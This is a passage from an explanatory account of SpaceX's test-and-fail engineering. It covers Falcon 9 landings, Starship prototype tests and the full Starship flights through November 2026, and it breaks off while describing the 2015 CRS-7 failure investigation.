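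In January 2016, Musk predicted that about 70 percent of that year's landings would succeed, and he hoped for 90 percent in 2017. Five of eight succeeded in 2016, and all 14 succeeded in 2017.

### Reuse and the record since

The stage that landed on the ship in April 2016 flew again on 30 March 2017 and landed a second time. Once stages could be reused, losing one in a test cost more. For two riskier trials, in December 2017 and January 2018, SpaceX chose boosters (first stages) that were on their second flight, the limit for their version. It brought them down on the sea to try harder landings without endangering a ship. The January booster stayed intact after falling over but broke up before SpaceX could try to recover it.

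SpaceX has since landed boosters hundreds of times. The News International's *SpaceX sets 32-hour launchpad turnaround record at Vandenberg with NROL-136 mission* (2026) dates the 680th recovery to 22 November 2026. Trackers differ slightly, but about 13 of roughly 690 attempts have failed, including the five failures of 2015 and 2016. The most-used booster, B1067, entered service in June 2021. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch Starlink mission on a Falcon booster’s record-breaking 37th flight* (2026) reported that it was due to fly for the 37th time in August 2026. Wall's *Happy Halloween! SpaceX launches 27 Starlink satellites to orbit from California* (2026) confirmed at the end of October that 37 flights was still the record.

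## Starship's ground tests and hop flights, 2019 to 2021

Customers who bought Falcon 9 launches also paid for the stages that SpaceX crashed while learning to land. Prototypes of Starship, the company's next rocket, carried no customers' payloads, so SpaceX had to absorb every loss. The full Starship has two stages and is about 120 metres tall, and SpaceX intends to reuse both stages. The upper stage, also called Starship, is a steel ship 50 metres tall and 9 metres wide, with Raptor engines that burn methane and liquid oxygen. From 2019 to 2021 SpaceX flew only prototypes of this upper stage, from Boca Chica on the coast of South Texas. It lost four of them on the ground and four in flight before one landed from an altitude of 10 kilometres and survived.

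### Steel ships in parallel

SpaceX planned to build Starship from carbon composite until late 2018, when it switched to type 301 stainless steel. The Space Review's *Starships are meant to fly* (2019) covers a September 2019 talk at Boca Chica in which Musk defended the choice. He argued that at the temperature of liquid oxygen, this steel has about the same effective strength as an advanced composite. It also tolerates much more heat during reentry, so the ship needs less shielding.

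Musk put steel at $2,500 a ton and carbon fibre at $130,000, so 100 tons would cost $250,000 in steel and $13 million in carbon fibre. In an interview cited in *Why Elon Musk Turned to Stainless Steel for SpaceX's Starship Mars Rocket* (2019), he gave a wider gap, with steel at $3 a kilogram and carbon fibre at nearly $200, because about a third of the carbon fabric ends up as scrap. These prices cover only raw material, not engines, electronics or labour.

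Steel also let SpaceX build prototypes without much of a factory. Welders assembled Mk1, the first full-size prototype, almost entirely in the open air, according to Teslarati, a news site that follows Musk's companies. Later prototypes had some shelter from the weather. Meanwhile, a second group was building Mk2 in a former steel yard in Florida, and Musk expected Mk3 to be finished within about three months and Mk4 within four or five. He said all this took less than 5 percent of the company's resources.

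SpaceX often left out parts that the next test did not need. It stripped one ship down to a single tank, flew two others without nose cones, and did not fit three engines until the prototype SN8 (serial number 8). Musk put off the orbital heat shield and the stage separation system until SN20.

SpaceX built quickly but missed Musk's forecasts. At the September 2019 talk, he predicted a 20-kilometre flight within two months and an attempt to reach orbit within six. No Starship flew higher than 150 metres until more than 14 months after the talk.

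### Bursting tanks, by accident and on purpose

Most of a Starship is two large tanks, so SpaceX first had to find out how much pressure its welds could hold. On 20 November 2019 engineers filled Mk1 with a very cold liquid and raised the pressure until the upper bulkhead, the dome that closes the tank, blew off. *SpaceX's 1st Full-Size Starship Prototype Suffers Anomaly in Pressure Test* (2019) reproduces a statement in which SpaceX said it had meant to pressurize the systems "to the max" and had already decided not to fly Mk1. But Musk had promised less than eight weeks earlier that Mk1 would fly. A commentary in Space Today argued that the engineers had probably been aiming for the highest pressure expected in flight, in which case the burst was a real failure. That reading seems more likely, although SpaceX may well have lost interest in flying the ship by then.

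The company then turned to separate test tanks, which it burst deliberately. It built the first in under three weeks and pressurized it on 10 January 2020 until it broke at 7.1 bar. Musk's target was 6 bar for an orbital flight without people and 8.5 bar for a flight with a crew, which includes a safety factor of 1.4. Teslarati estimated that this tank performed between 20 and more than 200 percent better than Mk1. The wide range suggests that outsiders knew little about Mk1's strength.

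A second tank sprang a leak at 7.5 bar. SpaceX repaired it and burst it at 8.5 bar in another test on 28 January, according to the fan site Tesmanian's article *SpaceX conducts cryogenic strength test on a Starship dome tank*. Some of the increase may have come from switching the test fluid from water to liquid nitrogen, because 301 steel gets stronger in the cold.

On 28 February the next full-size ship, SN1, burst near its base during a cold pressure test. Musk suspected a weld on the thrust puck, the part that carries the engines' push into the tank. SpaceX reduced SN2 to a tank containing that weld and tested it in early March, and SpaceNews reported that the weld held. This let SpaceX check the fix cheaply before building it into a whole ship.

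SpaceX continued its deliberate burst tests with a tank called SN7, made from a different steel, 304L. In June 2020 the tank leaked at 7.6 bar without bursting, which Musk took as support for the new alloy. A leak lets the pressure fall, whereas a tear destroys the vehicle. SpaceX burst the tank on purpose on 23 June (*Boom! SpaceX pops huge Starship SN7 test tank on purpose*, 2020). A later tank, SN7.1, reached 8 bar at the top and 9 bar at the base before failing. The extra bar at the base presumably came from the weight of the liquid. Engineers could compare the failure pressure from each burst with the last, much as F-1 engineers could compare the damping time after each bomb they set off in an engine.

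### Two ships lost to the test itself

SN3 collapsed during another cold test in April 2020, after engineers filled its upper tank with heavy liquid nitrogen but set the pressure in the lower tank too low. In a Starship, the methane tank sits above the oxygen tank, whose thin walls need gas pressure inside to hold up the load, like a drinks can that is strong while sealed. Musk called the failure a test configuration error in a post reproduced in NASASpaceflight's *Starship SN3 failure due to bad commanding. SN4 already under construction* (2020). The steel and welds were not at fault, and SpaceX learned almost nothing about the ship's strength.

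SN4 got further, firing its engine five times on the stand. About a minute after the fifth firing, on 29 May, a leak began, and a minute later the ship exploded, badly damaging the stand. Musk blamed "a minor test of a quick disconnect", the fitting through which propellant flows from the ground into the ship. Teslarati's *SpaceX Starship explosion explained Elon Musk* reports that work on replacement ships and mounts was already well advanced. SN5 was being assembled nearby.

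In a thread started by capngrog (2020) on PPRuNe, a forum for professional pilots, the member atakacs asked why SpaceX was blowing up four full rockets without getting off the ground, when engineers usually test components before assembling them. The objection has some force, because SN2 showed that SpaceX could test a suspect weld without a complete ship, and a written check of the pressure settings might have saved SN3. However, most of these "full rockets" were little more than tanks with at most one engine, so testing them was closer to testing components than it looked.

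The day before Musk's 2019 talk, Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's administrator, complained that SpaceX's crew capsule was overdue and said NASA wanted to see as much enthusiasm for it as for Starship. He was objecting to the company's priorities, not to the way it tested Starship.

### From Starhopper to SN6

SpaceX began flying before any full-size ship was ready. Starhopper, a steel test article with one Raptor engine, fired briefly twice while tethered in April 2019. It then flew to 20 metres on 25 July and 150 metres on 27 August, landing both times. SpaceX had asked to fly to 200 metres, but the FAA's hazard analysis delayed the test, and the agency allowed only a single flight to 150 metres. The FAA also raised the required insurance from $3 million to $100 million.

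SN5 made the same 150-metre hop on 4 August 2020, and SN6 repeated it on 3 September. Each flight lasted about 50 seconds. The hops showed that a Raptor could lift a full-size tank section, steer it and set it down gently, but they could not test Starship's planned method of returning to Earth.

### Falling on its belly

Starship falls on its side, kept level by four flaps, whereas a Falcon 9 stage falls engines-first. A cylinder 50 metres long and 9 metres wide has about seven times as much area on its side as on its end. If the drag coefficient were the same, the ship would fall on its side at about two fifths of the speed, so the engines would have much less speed to cancel. However, the ship then has to turn violently close to the ground. At a height of about 500 metres, the engines relight and swing it upright, drawing landing propellant from small header tanks.

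SpaceX flew this manoeuvre five times between December 2020 and May 2021. Most public information about the failures comes from Musk's posts (SpaceNews, 2021), because the company published only short statements.

SpaceX launched SN8 without the FAA's approval on 9 December 2020, and the ship flew to 12.5 kilometres. Musk had given it a one in three chance of landing in one piece, according to Scientific American. The ascent, the fall and the turn upright all worked, but the turn sloshed cold liquid methane into the warmer gas above it in the header tank. The gas condensed and the tank lost pressure, so the engines ran short of fuel and the ship hit the pad too fast. SpaceX responded by pressurizing the tank with helium, which does not condense at that temperature.

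SN9 did not get far enough to test the helium properly. On 2 February 2021 one of its engines failed to relight, and the ship turned too far and struck the pad at an angle. It needed two engines to land and had tried to start only two. Musk called this "foolish" in a reply that Futurism quoted, since the ship could have started all three and shut one down. Engineers can calculate the benefit of starting all three without a test flight. If each engine lights 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, two out of two will light 81 percent of the time, but at least two out of three will light 97 percent of the time.

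**SN10** lit all three engines for its landing on 3 March, shut down two of them and touched down on one. SpaceX's webcast host called it a beautiful soft landing, but the ship exploded about eight minutes later. Six days after the flight, Musk said it had touched down at 10 metres per second, enough to crush the legs and part of the skirt around the engines. He thought that helium bubbles from the header tank had entered the engine and reduced its thrust. SpaceX had introduced the helium to fix SN8's fault. In posts reproduced in Engadget's *Elon Musk reveals why the SN10 Starship exploded* (2021), he said that bubbles of methane gas would probably have turned back into liquid, and he took the blame for approving the change to helium.

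SN11 took off in thick fog on 30 March and blew up as its landing burn began. A small methane leak had started a fire on one engine, which damaged the electronics that controlled it. During the relight, the engine had a hard start, in which too much propellant collects before ignition and the pressure spikes. SpaceX's video shows a fire on the engine about 25 seconds after liftoff, so the ship may have flown with the fault for more than five minutes before the explosion. Light debris was found as far as 8 kilometres away, in a public viewing area, though the ship may have shed it during the ascent.

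**SN15** flew on 5 May and landed. A small fire at its base went out within 20 minutes.

### Ships built before the last lesson

After SN8's high-altitude flight, the next four followed at intervals of 55, 29, 27 and 36 days. SpaceX could fly this often because it already had the next ship. SN10 was standing near SN9's pad when SN9 crashed, but was not damaged, and SN11 was ready to roll out on the day SN10 landed. Building ships before earlier failures had been diagnosed also limited what SpaceX could change. Engineers could reprogram the engine start or alter how a tank was pressurized, but they could not redesign the plumbing of a finished ship.

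This probably explains why the failures resemble each other. SN8 and SN10 both landed too fast because fuel from the methane header tank did not reach the engines properly. SN9 and SN11 both had trouble with an engine at relight. The detailed causes differed, but a longer pause after SN8 might have let SpaceX find the helium problem or the lack of a spare engine through analysis.

After SN11, SpaceX judged that its older Starship design was no longer worth testing and skipped SN12, SN13 and SN14. Spaceflight Now's *Musk says methane leak doomed latest Starship test flight* (2021) reports that SpaceX never built them, while the fan-edited Starship SpaceX Wiki says it scrapped them. Flying an older ship can still make sense once it exists, because its steel and labour are already spent. The flight uses only propellant, crew time and the engines, though it also puts the pad at risk, and even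 a flawed ship adds experience with the ascent and the fall.

Musk said SN15 had hundreds of improvements to its structure, electronics, software and engines. It was nearly complete when SN11 exploded, and he hoped one of the improvements already fixed the leak. If not, he expected a retrofit to take a few days. Because so much changed at once, SN15's successful landing does not show which changes mattered. It is also weak evidence of reliability, since a design that failed half the time could easily have landed once. SpaceX retired SN15 the same month.

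The belly-first fall has a better record, having worked on all five flights. But five successes are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. The falls were also slow and far gentler than a return from orbit at about 25 times the speed of sound. Musk expected the ships from SN20 onwards to need many attempts before one survived the heat of reentry and landed intact.

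## Starship's full flight tests, 2023 to 2026

Nearly two years after SN15 landed, SpaceX flew the complete Starship for the first time. The ship sat on top of Super Heavy, a booster 71 metres tall with 33 Raptor engines and room for 3,400 tonnes of propellant. The booster has to lift the ship through the thick lower atmosphere, turn round and fly back to the launch site. The ship has to reach roughly orbital speed, survive reentry and land with the belly-first manoeuvre that the prototypes practised. Neither stage has landing legs, which saves weight, so two arms on the launch tower have to catch each one. Catching the stages should also let SpaceX fly them again sooner.

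SpaceX flew the full vehicle 15 times between April 2023 and November 2026. Flight 16 had not launched by 4 December, when *Два Starship, два космодрома и ловля обеих ступеней* (2026) gave mid-December as its expected launch date. The version numbers in the table refer to the ship. Supercluster's launch-tracker page *Starship 41*, which is based largely on SpaceX's flight reports, describes the booster on Flight 11 as first-generation, but other lists label the boosters on Flights 7 to 11 as Version 2. In a controlled splashdown, the stage slows itself to a soft landing on the sea.

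| Flight | Date | Version | Booster | Ship | Main fault | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 Apr 2023 | 1 | Breakup, stages still joined | Breakup, stages still joined | Leaks and fires cut control of the engines | Water-cooled pad, fire suppression, better flight termination |
| 2 | 18 Nov 2023 | 1 | Breakup after separation | Breakup late in ascent | Booster engines shut down; fire cut the ship's communications | 17 corrective actions |
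| 3 | 14 Mar 2024 | 1 | Breakup just above the sea | Breakup in reentry | Landing engines did not light; ship rolled out of control | Landing burn for the ship |
| 4 | 6 Jun 2024 | 1 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown | Heat damage to a flap | Backup layer under the heat shield |
| 5 | 13 Oct 2024 | 1 | Tower catch | Controlled splashdown | Heat damage to a flap | Steeper reentry with fewer tiles |
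| 6 | 19 Nov 2024 | 1 | Controlled splashdown, catch aborted | Controlled splashdown | Liftoff damaged the tower | Version 2 ship |
| 7 | 16 Jan 2025 | 2 | Tower catch | Breakup in ascent | Vibration caused propellant leaks | New fuel lines, vents, nitrogen purge |
| 8 | 6 Mar 2025 | 2 | Tower catch | Breakup in ascent | Hardware failure in a centre engine | Reinforced structure, better purge |
| 9 | 27 May 2025 | 2 | Breakup in landing burn | Breakup in reentry | Propellant line burst; ship's tank pressurization failed | Gentler booster descent |
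| 10 | 26 Aug 2025 | 2 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown | Damage around the ship's engines | New booster landing burn |
| 11 | 13 Oct 2025 | 2 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown | One booster engine failed to relight at first | Version 3 of both stages |
| 12 | 22 May 2026 | 3 | Hard splashdown | Controlled splashdown | Booster turned the wrong way; engines did not relight | New engine start sequence |
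| 13 | 24 Jul 2026 | 3 | Hard splashdown | Controlled splashdown | Some landing engines did not light | First attempt at orbit |
| 14 | 28 Sep 2026 | 3 | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown | One ship engine shut down early | Longer mission, tower catches planned |
| 15 | 13 Nov 2026 | 3 | Diversion, then destruction offshore | Tower catch | Booster ran short of propellant | Earlier engine cutoff (planned) |

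### The first launch

SpaceX launched Flight 1 from a pad that had no water system to absorb the heat and force of the engines. The exhaust wrecked the launch mount and damaged the nearby propellant tanks. Leaking propellant in the booster fed fires that cut the main flight computer's link to most of the engines. The rocket reached an altitude of 39 kilometres, lost its steering and began to tumble before the stages could separate.

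The onboard flight termination system then issued a destruct command. All its detonators fired, but the rocket did not break up until about 40 seconds later, 237 seconds after ignition, according to a SpaceX statement reproduced by the fan site Tesla Oracle. The delay was probably the flight's most serious fault, because SpaceX relies on that system to limit the damage when something else goes wrong. SpaceX strengthened and requalified the system before the next launch.

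Engineers could have learned some of these lessons without a flight. NASA's Saturn V pads had trenches to carry exhaust away in the 1960s, and engineers could have calculated the load of 33 engines on bare concrete. The FAA (2023) listed 63 corrective actions. They included extra design reviews, more analysis of safety-critical parts and tighter control of design changes, which are tools of analysis-first development. SpaceX also put a water-cooled steel plate under the mount, and inspectors found after Flight 2 that it needed little or no repair.

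### From the first breakups to a tower catch

Flight 2 introduced hot staging, in which the ship lights its engines while three of the booster's engines are still running, so the rocket never stops accelerating. SpaceX expected the change to raise the payload by about 10 percent. All 33 booster engines burned for their full planned time, and the stages separated. The booster then flipped and began its boostback burn, but several engines shut down and it broke up about 90 kilometres up. Late in the ship's burn, a fire cut off its communications, and the flight termination system destroyed the ship. Fortune (2024) reported that SpaceX had to make 17 fixes before flying again.

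On Flight 3 the ship completed its ascent burn for the first time. It opened its payload door and moved propellant from one of its own tanks to another, but it was rolling too much to relight an engine as planned. It was still rolling when it reentered the atmosphere, and contact ended about 49 minutes after liftoff. The booster lit only three engines for its landing burn and broke up about 460 metres above the sea.

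Both stages reached the sea under control on Flight 4. The booster aimed for an imaginary tower to rehearse a catch. Hot gas partly destroyed one of the ship's flaps, but the ship could still steer and came down about 6 kilometres from the centre of its target area. SpaceX had left off a few heat shield tiles on purpose to see how the heat affected the bare structure. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who catalogues launches, told Michigan Public (2024) that Starship was probably still a few test flights away from carrying cargo to orbit, but it took another ten.

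The tower caught the booster at the first attempt, on Flight 5, whereas Falcon 9 had failed four times before its first landing on a ship. By then SpaceX had the experience of hundreds of Falcon landings. It also reduced the risk to the pad by having the booster come down at sea unless thousands of conditions on the vehicle and the ground were right. On Flight 6, automatic checks detected a problem with the tower, which the liftoff had damaged, and the booster came down softly offshore.

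The ship on Flight 6 relit an engine in space and then survived a steeper reentry with fewer heat-shield tiles. By the end of 2024, SpaceX had brought three ships in a row through reentry to a controlled splashdown.

### Three lost ships and a test-stand explosion

Flight 7, in January 2025, was the first with a Version 2 ship, which had a revised structure and electronics. About two minutes into the ship's burn, cameras recorded a flash in the "attic", an unpressurized space at the rear of the ship between the oxygen tank and the heat shield. Pressure there rose, a sign of a leak. Two minutes later, a second flash started fires that kept burning, and all but one of the engines shut down. SpaceX lost contact with the ship about 8 minutes and 20 seconds after liftoff.

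SpaceX concluded that the most probable cause was a harmonic response several times stronger than any it had measured on the ground. Every pipe shakes easily at certain natural frequencies, and vibration builds up if pulses in the flow or the engine match one of them. The extra stress led to propellant leaks that the attic's vents could not clear.

The company then fired the next ship's engines on the ground for 60 seconds. To recreate the vibration, engineers tried several thrust levels and three arrangements of the fuel lines to the vacuum engines (those built for use in space). They changed the lines, the propellant temperature and the thrust, and added vents and a nitrogen purge to the attic. The same firing before Flight 7 might not have exposed the fault, because nobody knew which conditions to reproduce until the flight.

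Flight 8 flew 49 days after Flight 7 and lost its ship at almost the same point. A flash appeared near one of the three centre engines and an explosion followed. The other two centre engines and one vacuum engine stopped, and the ship tumbled. The Space Bucket's *We Now Know Exactly What Caused The Loss of Starship Flight 8* quotes SpaceX's explanation that a part failed inside the engine and let the propellants mix and ignite where they should not. Engineers ran more than 100 long engine firings in Texas to study the failure.

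On Flight 9 the ship finished its ascent burn, but a part that feeds pressurizing gas into the methane tank had failed. Pressure fell in the tank and rose in the nose cone, and the payload door did not open. The leak eventually overpowered the thrusters controlling the ship's angle, so it could not line up for reentry. The ship automatically vented its remaining propellant and broke up over the Indian Ocean.

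The booster on the same flight had flown before, on Flight 7, and 29 of its engines were also on their second flight. SpaceX brought it down at a steeper angle to the airflow so that drag would do more of the braking and the landing would need less propellant. The added force probably ruptured a propellant line, and the booster exploded about a kilometre above the Gulf of Mexico, according to *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures* (2025). This was much closer to test to failure than the loss of the ship was, because SpaceX had chosen the harder descent, kept the booster away from the tower and found a limit. It reduced the angle on later flights and designed larger fins for the next version.

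Observers disagree about whether the three ship losses were one problem or three. The Space Review reports SpaceX's view that Flights 7 and 8 failed for different reasons despite the similar timing. Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its 'Exploding Starships' Problem?* argues that all three ships suffered essentially the same kind of mishap, with leaks, fires and explosions in the fuel system. The root causes differ, but SpaceX's fixes partly support the critics' view, because the vents and the purge protect the ship against leaks from any source. The next engine, Raptor 3, also removes most of the joints that could leak into the attic.

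On 18 June 2025 the ship intended for Flight 10 exploded on its test stand as crews prepared to fire its engines. The explosion injured nobody but destroyed the ship and the surrounding equipment. SpaceX traced it to a damaged high-pressure nitrogen tank near the ship's nose. Flight 10 was delayed by about two months.

The early losses also kept SpaceX from collecting data on later phases of flight. No ship made a controlled reentry between 19 November 2024 and 26 August 2025, so engineers could not test heat shield changes under those conditions for nine months. Flights 7 to 9 also carried 22 dummy satellites in total but deployed none of them.

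### Flights 10 and 11

Both stages completed Flight 10. The ship released eight dummy satellites, relit an engine and splashed down within about 3 metres of its target, although reentry had badly damaged the area around its engines. During the booster's landing burn, SpaceX deliberately switched off one of the three centre engines, and a backup from the next ring took over, whereas SN9 had no such backup.

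Flight 11 repeated most of this and tested a landing burn planned for the next booster. Flight 11's own booster was on its second flight, and 24 of its 33 engines were reused, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship • Flight 11*. Although SpaceX had again removed tiles, the ship came through reentry mostly undamaged.

### Version 3

SpaceX then replaced nearly everything at once for Version 3, with new engines, a new launch pad, three large fins on the booster instead of four smaller ones, and a fuel line as big as a Falcon 9 first stage. KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026) lists further additions to the ship, including docking cones for missions to the Moon. Ground testing damaged the first Version 3 booster so badly that SpaceX scrapped it. Flight 12 came more than seven months after Flight 11, the longest gap in the series.

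Flight 12 flew on 22 May 2026. One booster engine stopped during the ascent with little effect, but the booster ran into trouble at separation. The ship's exhaust strikes the top of the booster during hot staging, so the order in which the ship's engines start affects which way the booster turns. According to Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026), SpaceX said the start sequence had made the booster flip about 90 degrees away from the intended direction. Five of the booster's 33 engines also had separate faults. Earlier boosters had used 13 engines for the boostback burn, but the new one needed all 33, and only 20 lit. One engine lit for the landing burn, and the booster hit the sea at high speed.

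The wrong turn arose from the interaction between the two stages, so a static fire of either stage alone could not have revealed it. That is a good argument for flying the whole vehicle. The same event also shows the drawback of changing so much at once, since two unrelated faults occurred in the same few seconds.

The ship did better, reaching its planned path despite losing one vacuum engine by burning the others for longer. It released 20 dummy satellites and two working ones, which photographed the ship in space. The ship then made a controlled splashdown.

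SpaceX changed the start sequence, the relight hardware and the limits at which software shuts an engine down. On 16 July, computers stopped the launch moments before liftoff because several engines failed to light, and SpaceX then replaced six engines (Fortune, 2026). Flight 13 launched eight days later. This time all 33 booster engines lit for the boostback burn, but the burn ended early and no more than ten of the 13 planned engines lit for landing. The booster hit the water hard again. The ship came down so gently that it stayed afloat after toppling over, and engineers saw an intact heat shield after a flight for the first time.

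Before Flight 14, every ship had flown just short of orbit, on a path that would bring it back into the atmosphere even if none of its engines relit. A ship in orbit needs an engine to bring it down, so SpaceX first had to show that the ship could relight one in space, which it did on Flights 6, 10, 11 and 13. On 28 September 2026, Flight 14 reached an orbit about 275 kilometres high and released 26 working satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. One of the ship's engines had shut down early during the ascent. Controllers cut the planned six orbits to just under two and brought the ship down in the North Pacific about three hours after launch. The booster made a controlled splashdown, the first for Version 3, although several engines failed on the way down.

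On 13 November SpaceX planned to catch both stages of Flight 15. The ship released another 26 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. About 22 and a half hours after liftoff, it returned to Texas, where the tower caught it. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Catches a Starship*, calls this the first return of a spacecraft from orbit to a catch at its launch site.

Flight 15's booster did not reach the tower for its planned catch. SpaceX spokesman Dan Huot first said that it had detected a guidance problem and diverted itself offshore (*SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch*). It hovered above the water and shut down its engines, and its flight termination system destroyed it. The next day Musk wrote that the engines had slightly underperformed and the booster had run low on fuel, in a post reproduced in HotAir's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026).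 The explanations are compatible, because a boostback burn that ends early leaves the booster off its return path, which the guidance system would detect. In early December SpaceX was still analysing the cause, according to Tesla Mag's *Starship vol 16* (2026).

Musk's remedy was to use better engines and shut them down about one second earlier during the ascent, saving propellant for the return. At a thrust of 7,590 tonnes and a specific impulse of 350 seconds, the booster burns about 22 tonnes of propellant per second, or 0.6 percent of a full load. The real saving would be smaller because the engines shut down in stages, but the figure suggests how little propellant the booster has left when it lands.

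### How steady was the learning?

SpaceX attributes its progress to "recursive improvement", in which each flight improves the next vehicle. Losses returned with each major redesign instead of mostly coming at the start, so this explanation is incomplete.

Version 1 lost its first three ships and brought the last three down under control. Version 2 also lost its first three, then brought two down under control. Version 3 has lost none in four flights, with three controlled splashdowns and one catch. First-generation boosters failed on their first three flights and succeeded on seven of the next eight, including three tower catches. The exception was Flight 9, whose booster flew a deliberately harsh descent. Version 3 boosters have hit the sea hard twice, landed softly on it once and diverted once, and the tower has caught none of them. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship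 labeling failed booster landing as 'mishap'* reported after Flight 12 that SpaceX had not had similar trouble with boosters since its early flights.

The redesigns do not explain every loss. Flight 7's vibration and Flight 12's wrong turn are the clearest cases of new faults, but the engine that failed on Flight 8 belonged to a generation that had already flown on Version 1, so the same failure might have struck an older ship. The three good splashdowns that ended Version 1 were weak evidence of reliability, because three successes in a row are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. The drop in reliability from Version 1 to Version 2 may therefore have been smaller than it appeared.

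Ships got further within each version. Flight 7's ship lasted a little over eight minutes, Flight 8's lasted about nine and a half, and Flight 9's lasted 46 and completed its ascent burn. Some of what SpaceX learned also carried over to the next redesign. If Version 3 ships had still failed three times in five, as Version 2 ships did, the chance of four successes in a row would have been only 2.6 percent.

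SpaceX also meant each redesign to increase payload, which a count of recoveries leaves out. Flight 6 carried a toy banana. Version 2 ships carried up to about 20 tonnes of dummy satellites, and Version 3 has twice put about 44 tonnes of working satellites into orbit. SpaceX replaced a booster it had learned to catch with one meant to carry more, and it now has to learn to catch the new one.

Scientific American's *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (2026) described Flight 13 as the second successful test in a row, with a caveat, though the booster had hit the sea hard both times. That description is fair to the ship, but customers who need cheap launches depend on the recovery of both stages.

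### What SpaceX has spent

SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on Starship by the time of its stock market filing, compared with about $400 million to develop Falcon 9, according to figures obtained by Reuters and published in Telegraph India's *SpaceX invests over $15 billion in Starship in push for airline-like rocketry*. The Starship total predates Flight 12. The two figures are not directly comparable, because customers paid for most of Falcon 9's landing tests and Falcon 9 never had to recover its upper stage.

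SpaceX spent $3 billion on research and development in its space business in 2025, all of it on Starship. In 2024 it spent $1.8 billion on research and development across the whole space business. Starship flew five times in 2025, which averages $600 million per flight, but that includes work on Version 3, engines and new launch pads, so losing one vehicle cost much less. Even so, few other companies could have paid for three consecutive ship losses and then a complete redesign.

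### What Starship has not yet done

No ship has flown twice. SpaceX first caught one in November 2026, and engineers do not yet know how much work its heat shield needs between flights. Two boosters have flown a second time, both in 2025, but neither was a Version 3 booster. Before Flight 12, Chris Quilty, who runs a space research firm, told Reuters that SpaceX was getting close but that nobody yet knew whether it could "do it repeatedly", and a single ship catch does not answer that question.

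SpaceX has also never moved propellant from one ship to another in orbit. The transfer on Flight 3 took place inside a single ship. A Starship bound for the Moon reaches low orbit with its tanks nearly empty, so tankers have to refill it with liquid oxygen and methane that must stay extremely cold. SpaceX concedes in its filing that it has not demonstrated this refueling, according to Financial Express' *$15 Billion space bet*. SpaceX has not landed anything on the Moon either.

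NASA has contracts with SpaceX and Blue Origin for lunar landers under Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Artemis III, planned for mid-2027, will test docking in Earth orbit between NASA's Orion capsule and one or both landers. SpaceX needs only an ordinary Starship with a docking adapter for this test, and the crew will not board it. A landing with astronauts could follow in 2028, using whichever lander is safer and ready first. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2026 that SpaceX was more than a year behind its original schedule for key events, including an uncrewed landing, and called the Raptor engine a "top risk". NASA officials replied that the assessment did not reflect all the recent changes to the Artemis plan, but they offered no technical corrections.

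Estimates of the number of tanker flights needed for one lunar landing range from six to 22. SpaceX has never launched more than five Starships in a year, although Kathy Lueders, who runs its Texas site, had hoped for as many as 25 in 2025. At five a year, launching the tankers for one landing would take between 14 months and more than four years.

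## Finding the cause: telemetry, wreckage and the Falcon 9 losses of 2015 and 2016

SpaceX could redesign Starship's fuel lines after Flight 7 because cameras and pressure sensors had recorded where the leak began. A failure is useful to engineers only if they can work out its cause from telemetry, video and wreckage. The two Falcon 9s that SpaceX lost in June 2015 and September 2016 were hard to diagnose because each failure took less than a second.

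### From the sensor to the ground

A pressure sensor usually contains a thin diaphragm that bends as the pressure rises. A strain gauge is a fine metal track glued to a part, and its electrical resistance changes when the part stretches. Thermocouples produce a voltage that depends on temperature, and accelerometers measure vibration. Onboard electronics turn these signals into time-stamped numbers and combine them into a stream that transmitters send to ground stations. Onboard cameras send video the same way. Cameras on the ground also record video, and bystanders' footage has helped investigators track falling Starship debris.

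The radio link has limited capacity, so engineers choose how often each sensor takes a reading. One reading a second may be enough for a tank that warms slowly. Measuring a vibration takes more than two readings per cycle, so a sensor following the 500-hertz wave in the F-1 engine would need more than 1,000 a second. The 2015 Falcon 9 failure lasted 0.893 seconds from the first sign of trouble to the loss of telemetry, and the 2016 failure lasted 0.093 seconds. A sensor taking ten readings a second would have taken about nine during the first failure and at most one during the second.

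The last readings before a breakup are the most valuable and the easiest to lose. Any still in a computer's memory when the vehicle comes apart never reach the ground. NASA's *SpaceX CRS-7 Accident Investigation Report* (2018) attributes the loss of substantial portions of the data from the 2015 failure to delays caused by a new SpaceX telemetry format.

An onboard recorder has no such delay, but searchers have to find it in the wreckage. The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, after foam from its fuel tank had made a hole in its left wing during launch. Columbia was the first Shuttle to reach orbit, and it still carried a tape recorder and hundreds of sensors that engineers had installed to study its early flights. Searchers found the recorder that March with the tape still readable. It had recorded unusual strain in the left wing nearly six minutes before flight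 controllers noticed anything wrong, which helped the accident board locate the hole.

Instruments add weight and wiring, and technicians have to maintain them. NASA took instruments off the later Shuttles, which it regarded as operational vehicles rather than test craft. If one of those had broken up as Columbia did, investigators would have known much less about where the damage started.

### Fault trees

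A fault tree starts with the failure, such as a burst tank, and branches downward into everything that could have caused it. At an "or" junction, any one of the causes below is enough. For example, a tank can burst because the pressure rose too high or because the wall was too weak. At an "and" junction, all the causes below have to occur together, as fuel, oxygen and an ignition source must for a fire to start.

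Investigators can close an "and" branch by ruling out any one of its causes, but they must rule out every cause of an "or" branch to close it. They do much of this with telemetry. For instance, if an engine's pressures were normal until after the tank burst, the engine did not burst the tank.

Without data, engineers can rule out few of the causes on the fault tree. If ten equally likely causes remain, fixing one gives them a 10 percent chance of having fixed the right one. Fixing all ten means making nine unnecessary changes, each of which could introduce a new fault. Rocketdyne had this problem with the F-1's oxygen pump until one engine failed without burning.

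Investigators can also try to reproduce the failure on the ground. A successful reproduction proves that a suspected cause could have destroyed the vehicle, but not that it did.

### CRS-7, June 2015

On 28 June 2015 a Falcon 9 launched on the CRS-7 mission, carrying a Dragon capsule with almost two tonnes of cargo for the International Space Station. About 139 seconds into the flight, the second stage's oxygen tank burst. The nine first-stage engines kept burning for several seconds. The capsule survived the burst and kept transmitting until it dropped below the horizon. Ground cameras recorded gas escaping from the second stage about eight seconds before the whole vehicle began to break up.

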